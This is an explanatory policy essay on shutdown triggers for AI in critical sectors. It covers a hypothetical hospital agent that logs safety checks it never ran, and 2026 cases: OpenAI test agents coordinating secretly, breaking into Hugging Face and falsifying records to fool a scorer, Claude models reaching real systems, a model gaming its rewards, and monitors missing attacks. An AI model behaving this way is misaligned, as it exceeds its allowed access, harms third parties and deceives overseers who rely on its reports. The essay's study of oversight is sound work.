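# Shutdown triggers agreed in advance for AI systems in critical sectors

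## What a shutdown trigger is and why it is agreed in advance

A shutdown trigger is a rule, fixed before an AI system goes into service, that specifies the evidence on which the organisation running the system must halt it. Such rules matter most in critical sectors such as hospitals, power grids, vehicle fleets and armed forces, where a misbehaving system can kill people and switching it off is expensive and sometimes dangerous. The evidence is a sign that the system has sabotaged its own task, deceived its overseers or gone beyond its limits. Such signs almost always have a possible innocent explanation as well, and the organisation that must interpret them is usually the one that would pay for the halt.

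A hospital might use an AI agent to order medication. The agent reads the patient's chart, drafts a prescription, sends it to a separate program that checks for dangerous drug interactions, and logs each step. A pharmacist compares the log with the checking program's records. For eleven orders in the past week, the log has a timestamped line reading "interaction check passed", but the checking program has no record of a request. None of the eleven patients was harmed. The agent has falsified its log, at least in the plain sense that it recorded checks that never happened.

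The hospital's managers have plenty of innocent explanations. The checking program may have timed out, and the agent's software may write the log line before the answer comes back. A language model produces likely text, so after thousands of entries ending in "passed" it may write another, whatever happened to the check. A maintenance job may have wiped the missing requests. Someone on the ward may have told the agent to hurry, or a contractor may have been running a test on live records. All of these things happen in ordinary software. A more worrying explanation is that the agent skipped the check because it slowed the agent down, and wrote the line so that nobody would notice. If so, it may be doing the same where there is no second record.

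The hospital in this story is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system in its own service. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually still serves it. The pharmacist found a caught attempt, which is an action by the system, recorded by the operator or another party, that looks like deliberate sabotage, deception of its overseers or evasion of its limits. The action only has to look deliberate because intent may never be proven, and a rule that required proof might never take effect. This standard allows false alarms, in which the evidence meets the trigger although the system attempted nothing.

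### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has to settle six matters before deployment, and a gap in any of them gives the operator a way round the rest.

The first part of a shutdown trigger is the evidence, which should be a fact that people can check. For example, a pharmacist and a lawyer would probably agree on whether there was "a log entry for a safety check of which the checking program has no record". "Serious loss of confidence in the system" is a weaker trigger because it describes a feeling, and managers can say they don't have it.

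Somebody must then judge whether the evidence meets the description. If the operator does this itself, the trigger is self-judging, meaning that the party it applies to decides whether the condition has been met. A regulator, an insurer, an outside auditor or the developer could judge instead, and a simple program might be enough to detect a mismatch between two logs. Even with an outside judge, the party entitled to enforce the trigger can choose not to, which is called a waiver, and the parties to a contract can renegotiate it.

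The action must be defined just as carefully, since "halt" could mean stopping one copy of the agent, stopping every copy in the building, or blocking new prescriptions while the agent goes on summarising notes. There must also be a fallback, which is the staff, older software or manual procedure that does the work in the meantime. A deadline sets how soon all this must happen, so that the operator can't keep the system running simply by saying it is investigating. The restart condition sets out what the operator must show, and to whom, before the system may run again, because otherwise a reboot would satisfy the clause.

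Most of these parts appear in a framework for AI developers in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The framework borrows from incident response in cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, a developer sets its triggers, settles who has authority to decide and defines fallbacks for its customers. *Deployment corrections* also recommends that contracts allow the developer to interrupt the service, so that no customer can treat an interruption as a breach. It acknowledges that a company might still hesitate to withdraw a model, because doing so carries reputational, financial and legal risks, and a competitor who cares less about safety may get ahead.

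The framework from O'Brien and colleagues covers only models that the developer still controls, typically because customers reach them over a network. If an operator downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, no developer can cut it off, so the operator must rely on its own trigger. The framework's exemptions also need scrutiny. In an invented scenario, a company responds to misuse by limiting how often customers can call its model, but exempts customers approved in advance, such as emergency services and the energy sector. That makes sense when the danger comes from strangers misusing the model, but if the danger is the model's own conduct, the exemption leaves it running where sabotage would do the most damage.

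### Attempts, capabilities and harm

A trigger can depend on a system's capabilities instead of a caught attempt. Developers have often promised to add safeguards, or to stop, once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. These tests can take place before any patient encounters the system. But a capability is not evidence of what a system has done, and a hospital can hardly halt an agent for having the abilities it was bought for.

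A trigger could also be based on harm, such as a set number of injured patients or megawatts lost. Harm is hard to explain away, but this kind of trigger fires too late for the people already harmed, and a system that sabotages its work skilfully will make the harm look like bad luck. In a hospital, where very sick people die every day under correct treatment, a harm trigger might need months of statistics before it fired.

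A trigger based on a caught attempt can fire on the morning the pharmacist compares the records, even though all eleven patients are unharmed. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what an action meant, and the operator's interests can influence that decision. AI safety researchers expect the same problem with developers. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* proposes that a company that finds one of its production models seriously trying to escape or to sabotage research should disclose this, halt virtually all use of models that capable, and restart only with the agreement of independent experts. The paper adds the guess that companies deploying such models will not behave so responsibly.

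### Binding a later choice

Precommitment means binding oneself to a choice in advance, so that departing from it later is impossible or carries a penalty. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster based his account of it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) on an episode in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer for the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to raise the probability of carrying out another later.

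Two details of the Ulysses story apply to the hospital. Ulysses tells the crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, so the rule already covers the moment when he argues against it. The crew have wax in their ears, so the song cannot sway the people holding the ropes. A hospital lacks this second protection if it leaves the shutdown decision to the executive whose budget depends on the agent.

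In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster took back much of what he had said about constitutions as self-binding, because their framers mostly bind other people. An operator's shutdown trigger raises the same problem. The board members who signed the deployment plan may have left by the time the pharmacist opens the log, and the managers on duty are bound by a promise they didn't make and may think foolish.

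Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, treated commitment as a way to influence another party. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, provided that the other side can see this and believes it is irreversible. An operator's promise to halt an AI system influences regulators, patients and insurers in the same way, because they accept the system partly on the expectation that the operator will keep the promise. A promise that the operator can quietly drop should do much less to win their acceptance.

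Schelling also wrote about people who need protection from themselves, and a case in his 1984 article is close to a shutdown trigger. A cocaine addiction clinic in Denver invited patients to write a letter incriminating themselves, leave it with the clinic and submit to random laboratory tests. A physician might address his letter to the state board that could revoke his licence. If a test showed cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. The evidence was specific, a laboratory analysed the sample, the clinic acted on the result, and the patient had no say in whether the test counted.

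These examples all involve a person who will be weaker later, or an opponent. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise without either. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's aims are the same and nothing unforeseen has happened. Their example is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it announces that it will build no dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government's sensible choice will be to protect them, so they build. The government reasons well at every step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. It would have done better with a rule it could not revise.

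The hospital's promise works the same way. The hospital gains something by making it before deployment, perhaps a licence, a lower insurance premium or the consent of the medical staff. By the morning of the falsified log, the hospital already has these benefits, and the promise has become only a burden to it.

### Three reasons for carrying on

An operator that promised to halt a system may keep it running for one of three reasons. It may be interpreting the evidence in its own favor. It may have read the evidence correctly and found that most of the loss would fall on other people. Or it may have learned something since making the promise that changes the odds. Only the third is a good reason to leave the operator any discretion.

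Some invented figures show how they differ. Suppose the hospital believes, before deployment, that letting the agent keep running after a caught attempt would carry a 30% chance of a $50 million loss. Halting the agent would remove that risk but cost $8 million in extra staff and delayed treatment. The hospital compares the expected cost of continuing (the chance times the loss) with the cost of halting.

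| Situation | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of halting | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, chance put at 30% | 0.30 × $50M = $15M | $8M | Promises to halt |
| After the catch, event called a malfunction, chance put at 10% | 0.10 × $50M = $5M | $8M | Continues |
| The same, with a $12M penalty enforced one time in four | $5M + 0.25 × $12M = $8M | $8M | Indifferent |
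| Chance still put at 30%, but the hospital bears only 40% of the loss | 0.30 × 0.40 × $50M = $6M | $8M | Continues |

The break-even chance is 16%, since 16% of $50 million is $8 million, the cost of the halt. A manager who wants to keep the agent does not have to believe that it is safe, only that the danger is about half what everyone thought last year. That is easy to believe with a list of innocent explanations at hand. This is motivated reading, which requires no lying, and it is why the penalty in the table has to be so large. Because the hospital expects to pay the penalty only one time in four, it must exceed $12 million, one and a half times the cost of the halt, to make halting worthwhile again. If enforcement were certain, anything above $3 million would be enough. The odds of a penalty being waived matter as much as its size in this calculation, though most operators probably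 think about the size first.

In the last row, the hospital reads the evidence correctly and still puts the chance of the loss at 30%. It continues because $30 million of the $50 million would fall on patients, their families, insurers or the state. Since it bears only 40% of the loss, its break-even chance rises from 16% to 40%. Better evidence or a more honest manager would not change its decision. As in the flood plain example, the hospital would never have wanted this halt for its own sake, and agreed to it because that was a condition of deployment. A remedy has to make the operator bear more of the loss or give the decision to someone else. If a hospital bears 40% of the loss and also rereads the event as a 10% risk, it weighs an expected loss of $2 million against the $8 million cost of halting. At the same odds of enforcement, only a penalty above $24 million would make it halt.

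The sums also assume that a halt will still cost $8 million on the day, but it may not. If the hospital has since let its night pharmacists go and a halt now costs $16 million, it will continue even if it puts the risk at the full 30% and bears the whole loss itself, because the expected loss is only $15 million. This is a real change in the facts, but the hospital caused it, which is a reason for a trigger to require the operator to keep its fallback in working order.

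Real new information is the difficult case, because an outsider can't tell it from motivated reading. In both, the estimate falls from 30% to 10%. A rigid rule to halt wastes $3 million if 10% is right and saves $7 million if 30% is right. If no one can tell which estimate is correct, always halting is better than always continuing as long as the true figure is 30% in more than three cases out of ten. A wise and disinterested judge would do better than either policy by halting in only some cases. The argument for a fixed trigger is that the operator is unlikely to be such a judge when the decision has to be made.

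The hospital's original estimate of 30% already took account of innocent explanations. It knew before deployment that software times out and that clocks disagree, which is why it did not say 90%. The mere existence of an innocent explanation should therefore not change the estimate later. To get from 30% to 10% by the ordinary rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' theorem), the hospital needs evidence nearly four times as likely to appear if the agent is harmless as if it is dangerous. A message from the developer saying that this is probably a known bug, written before anyone there has looked at the log, would arrive in either case and should barely change the estimate. An engineer who reproduces the fault on a test machine, with the same false line appearing every time the checking program times out, may well have supplied strong enough evidence. A trigger can allow for such evidence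 in its restart condition, so that the agent stops first and restarts only after someone other than the hospital's managers has seen the engineer's result.

### Experiments on escalating commitment

The experiments closest to the question of how strongly people are drawn to the convenient reading concern investment. In the classic one, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business school students played an executive in a company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to put into one of two product lines, consumer or industrial. Some students chose the line themselves, and others read that somebody else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or gone on losing money. Finally, they divided $20 million more between the two lines as they liked. The students put far more into the failing line when they had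 picked it themselves, although responsibility for the first choice should have made no difference, since that $10 million was gone whoever had spent it. Staw named this pattern escalating commitment.

The hospital is in a similar position, because the managers who read the log are often the ones who chose the agent, and a caught attempt is bad news about their choice. But the finding is well known and less secure than that suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the study in Polish with the same scenario and a final sample of 365, about 50% larger than the original. Participants put more money into the line that was doing well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (F = 0.05, p = 0.83). The original study's central finding was an interaction between having made that choice and seeing good or bad results,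 and the replication did not detect one (F = 0.15, p = 0.70).

The two studies differ in a way that may matter here. In the original, students who made the first choice also wrote a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step, reasoning that writing also improves memory of the material and so confounds the result. If justifying a decision helps commit people to it, the omission would weaken the effect. Operators do justify their decisions in writing, in procurement papers and safety assessments, so the original design may be closer to their position, though this is a guess that the replication did not test.

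Other replication attempts were published in between. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an open-research network's atlas of replications, lists one from 2022 as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. It seems fair to say that escalation happens to some people in some conditions, and to be wary of any policy that assumes it always happens. The case for a trigger does not require that assumption, because the hospital that bears 40% of the loss in the table above continues even without any psychological bias.

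*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) is useful for drafting triggers because it compares several techniques for making people respond to bad news about a losing project. In one technique, which is close to a shutdown trigger, the decision-maker sets a minimum target in advance and changes policy if the result falls below it. This was among the three most effective techniques tested. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had to report it and judging people by how they decided rather than by how things turned out.

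The evidence for minimum targets is thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a single replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They tested a different technique, judging people by their process. Their first experiment followed the original as closely as they could manage but did not reproduce its effects, so they ran a second that put more pressure on participants to account for themselves. The result on minimum targets is therefore unrefuted, but it rests on one study from 1992. The target in that study also differs from the trigger in a hospital. A product line's sales can be checked against a number, while deciding whether a line in a log was a deception takes interpretation. The technique can be expected to work for triggers only as far as they make their evidence as countable as sales.

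If the person who made the first decision is the problem, a different person could make the second. Staw and another organisational researcher, Jerry Ross, had recommended this based largely on experiments with students. Dunegan, a management scholar at Cleveland State University, tested the advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the two decisions. Dunegan found no support for another part of the advice, that lowering the risk attached to a project's failure would make people more willing to give it up. McNamara (2002) cites field data from which Staw, Barsade and Koput concluded in 1997 that turnover among top managers led banks to cut their commitment to failing courses of action. A hospital can get the same benefit without dismissing anyone if its deployment plan names a judge for the trigger who had no part in choosing the agent.

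## How AI companies acted after their own agents were caught in 2026

In the summer of 2026 two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each disclosed that agents running on their models had broken into other organisations' computers while taking tests. Each company had to interpret the evidence and bear the consequences of any halt, much as the hospital would. American law did not specify when either had to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties to stop in only seven. None of the forty sets out fully when a halted system may run again. The two companies' conduct is therefore some evidence of how an operator behaves when it has no binding duty to stop.

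### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products to measure the agents' full ability. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

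According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board agents had set up, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages to one another and probing the internal network, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the gaps they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents set up a new message board.

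The decision of 27 June is the real case most like the pharmacist's morning with the log. The staff knew that the activity came from AI agents, which test the agents were taking and roughly what they were doing. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to carry on. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an intrusion looks like a sign that the test is working. If that was the reasoning, it relied on an innocent explanation that anyone could have written down before the test began, and that would fit both an agent that kept to its task and one that had left it.

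The restart on 7 July went wrong in another way. The responders put the agents back to work because they had repaired the software, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had to show that the agents themselves were fit to resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, although other responders had found it a week earlier.

A rule to halt any run in which isolated agents exchange messages would have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now stresses better detection, and says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. An earlier alert to that team would have been useful, but OpenAI's staff already had two weeks' warning and no rule for how to respond.

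### Discovery and halt

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It went public on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert about agents inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

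OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 and 20 July and blocked the test altogether. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model at the centre of the attack. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Even with full control of its own machines, OpenAI needed nine days to find everything it meant to stop. An operator that writes "halt all copies" into a deployment plan should probably check beforehand that it can list them.

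OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose agents had also taken part. Some of those agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the events did not affect the availability of its products, so a hospital using the model would have noticed no interruption. OpenAI has a reason for treating the two settings differently. In its own tests, the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. But OpenAI designed that test after the incident, and no outside party has confirmed the result. Redwood Research proposed a much stronger response, in which a developer in this position would halt virtually all use of models that capable.

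### What the agents were after

In July OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the models seemed to be looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malice on OpenAI's part.

The fullest outside check came from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already derived the answers they needed, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how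 they had obtained them. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer and did not mention deceiving people in their reasoning.

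The July explanation was right that the agents were trying to pass a test, but it missed the scale of their cooperation, the falsified records and the agents' recognition that they were out of bounds. Perez describes it as an account of a single system straying in pursuit of its task, and notes that the August reports superseded it. The operator can be right about the motive and still have no good reason to continue, because an agent that falsifies its records to earn a good score is very close to what the pharmacist fears. Under the definition of a caught attempt, it would not be a false alarm.

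OpenAI's explanation that impossible tasks triggered the agents' behaviour has held up better. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues also traced the behaviour to agents with impossible tasks. OpenAI can remove such tasks from a test, but they will still come up in a hospital, where a drug may be out of stock or half a patient's history missing.

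The three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's handling of the investigation and its planned remedies. The advice of 27 June therefore rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with access to the models, complete transcripts and staff.

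### The August pause

OpenAI had set one trigger in advance, based on a model's capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules first published in 2023, requires extra safeguards once a model may be able to carry out severe cyberattacks. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had this ability, and that it would slow development until the safeguards were ready (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

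In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused for the incident alone.

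The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had written the threshold, decided that the model met it, and designed and approved the remedy. It nonetheless reports that the halt caused great cost and delay to its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

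### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. It found three incidents in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet from or through a test partner's environment and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic reported the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

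Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding with its partner. In its instructions, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) named the partner as Irregular and blamed a misconfiguration there. On this account, Claude acted sensibly given the false information it had.

A month later, Anthropic qualified that reading in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It still partly blamed the setup, but it also faulted the models for recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and for motivated reasoning. The models met evidence that the internet was real and may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A manager might make the same mistake with the pharmacist's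 log. Anthropic called these findings preliminary and said it had not settled how far the models knew what they were doing. A separate case supports the view that the models' conduct was partly at fault. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given that model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain its conduct.

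Anthropic also changed its account of its pauses. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic did not date the suspension, but a suspension of several weeks in August probably overlapped with its statement to Axios.

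The same post revealed two earlier halts. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after noticing that the model had begun to game its rewards. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because its staff were building new ones faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and readmitted them only after repairs.

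Anthropic also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This is the most direct evidence from 2026 of people explaining a warning away. The company does not say why the reviewers did this, but they may have been overloaded, since by spring faults were appearing faster than Anthropic could fix them. In response, it has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag, which would help whether or not overload was the cause.

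### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Agents at the Department of Education's site found keys for software developers, though they collected only public data. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Associated Press reporter Condon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had paused the training within hours. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

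OpenAI later gave a different event as the cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates this to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably a misprint. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may already have been considering a halt for days when the government story broke. Outsiders cannot tell which event led to the pause, because there was no rule published beforehand for what would trigger one.

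OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about six days after it had stopped, by Condon's account, and the public learned of the restart on 23 October. Before restarting, OpenAI cut off its most advanced models' access to the live internet during training, had teams of agents attack the new defences, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI alone decided that these changes were enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses that they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

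### A halt ordered by the government

Anthropic's halt in June was very different. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

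Perez describes a government directive that was never published and had no stated legal basis. Officials cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a transparent statutory process. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass.

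The directive had more force than the companies' voluntary pauses. Anthropic complied despite disagreeing with it, and the halt affected paying customers, which neither company's pauses had done. However, the government was concerned about what people might do with the models, and no one had accused Claude of attempting anything. Without published criteria, Anthropic could not have prepared for the order, and nobody else could judge whether the new classifier was the right condition for lifting it. Customers who had built a service on Fable 5 fared worst, because they needed a fallback after three days, whatever their own deployment plans said about shutdown.

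### Did the companies explain the evidence away?

Each of the halts in the table below came without an order from outside, and in each the company itself decided when to restart.

| What the company caught | When it first noticed | What it halted | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents communicating, then attacking Hugging Face | Late May | Tests from 19 July, the research models by 29 July, some training for two weeks or more | Attack on 21 July, training pause on 18 August |
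| Claude entering three organisations' systems | Late July, for acts from April on | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Incidents on 30 July, pauses on 31 August |
| OpenAI research model reaching the internet | 20 September | Training and evaluation until 1 October | Pause in late September, restart on 23 October |
| Mythos Preview gaming its rewards | February | Three days of training, discarded | 31 August |
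| Flawed training environments at Anthropic | Spring | Changes to environments, for about a month | 31 August |

The record gives the suspicion some support. OpenAI's staff looked at the right evidence on 27 June and let the run continue. Both companies' first public explanations left out the facts that reflected worst on their models, which the companies supplied about a month later. But neither explanation was simply false, since OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and someone had left Claude's test environment open to the internet. An operator under pressure may be able to give a true but incomplete explanation instead of a false one.

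Outside pressure explains much of the timing, but not all of it. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym because of an alert from its own network, before it connected that alert with Hugging Face. Its much wider halts came after it made the connection. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and some of the break-ins it found were already three months old.

A defender of the companies could say that they stopped repeatedly, at considerable cost, though nothing bound them to. Anthropic's halts in February and April are the best evidence, because no outsider was pressing for them and the company told nobody for months. Anthropic also published three break-ins that it had found in its own files, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This conduct looks better than the response to most AI incidents. Perez had two language models code about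 1,400 reports of harm from AI systems, and the models classified roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained as ones in which nobody had stopped the system.

This defence is strongest where the company had its own reasons to stop. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, so Anthropic would have borne much of the loss from carrying on in February. In June, OpenAI's test run mostly endangered other organisations, and OpenAI carried on until July. Its position was like that of the hospital that bears only 40% of the loss. A single decision cannot prove that OpenAI carried on for this reason, but it suggests that an operator's willingness to halt over its own problems is a poor guide to whether it will halt when the risk falls on others.

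The voluntary halts also differ from the one a hospital would face. Apart from limiting some internal use, the companies stopped tests and training, which delayed their work and cost them money, but no patients depended on that work. An operator that halts a live medication system needs a fallback the same day, and the companies' conduct doesn't show that such an operator would halt without a binding commitment.

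### The thirty-minute rule

By the end of the summer, OpenAI had adopted something close to a fixed halt condition. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since an unresolved alert now leads to a halt. The rule covers training and testing with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all internal use of Astra with tools.

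OpenAI's rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if the system had ranked that alert as severe. The responders had confirmed that the agents were communicating, so they could hardly have called the alert a false positive in the ordinary sense. They might still have called it one by arguing that odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI's published account of the rule does not rule out that argument, and the people who would have to reject it work for OpenAI, so the company still decides whether its own trigger has been met. The wording "expected to pause" is also weaker than "must".

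OpenAI intends to take people out of some of these decisions. It is building tools to end a test when nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. But an automatic shutdown still depends on monitoring to detect the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Twenty of the attacks were missed in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

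OpenAI also runs a version of this monitoring on Astra in commercial use, where it automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing, which leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A hospital that connects its software this way therefore has a shutdown trigger it did not write, and it needs a fallback for false alarms.

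The more general rules are unfinished. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and was drawing up severity levels, each with a set response, for misbehaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents. It had not published the levels or said which would require a halt, and it was still working out who may approve a restart.

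## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

OpenAI wrote its thirty-minute rule after its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic had tried to set its rule before an incident. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

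### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably refuses this help even to a determined user. It may store the model only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it, and it shouldn't keep the model at all if it can't meet these conditions.

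Karnofsky hoped that this form of commitment would appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect it late, or never, can still sign, because until the danger comes the commitment requires little more than testing.

The tests are the weak point. Ideally, researchers would give novices some equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare their results with a control group's. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If the model answers badly, it is probably harmless, but good answers are much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

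### What Anthropic promised, and who could change it

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The third, ASL-3, covered models that could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. The 2023 text, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its ability to comply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

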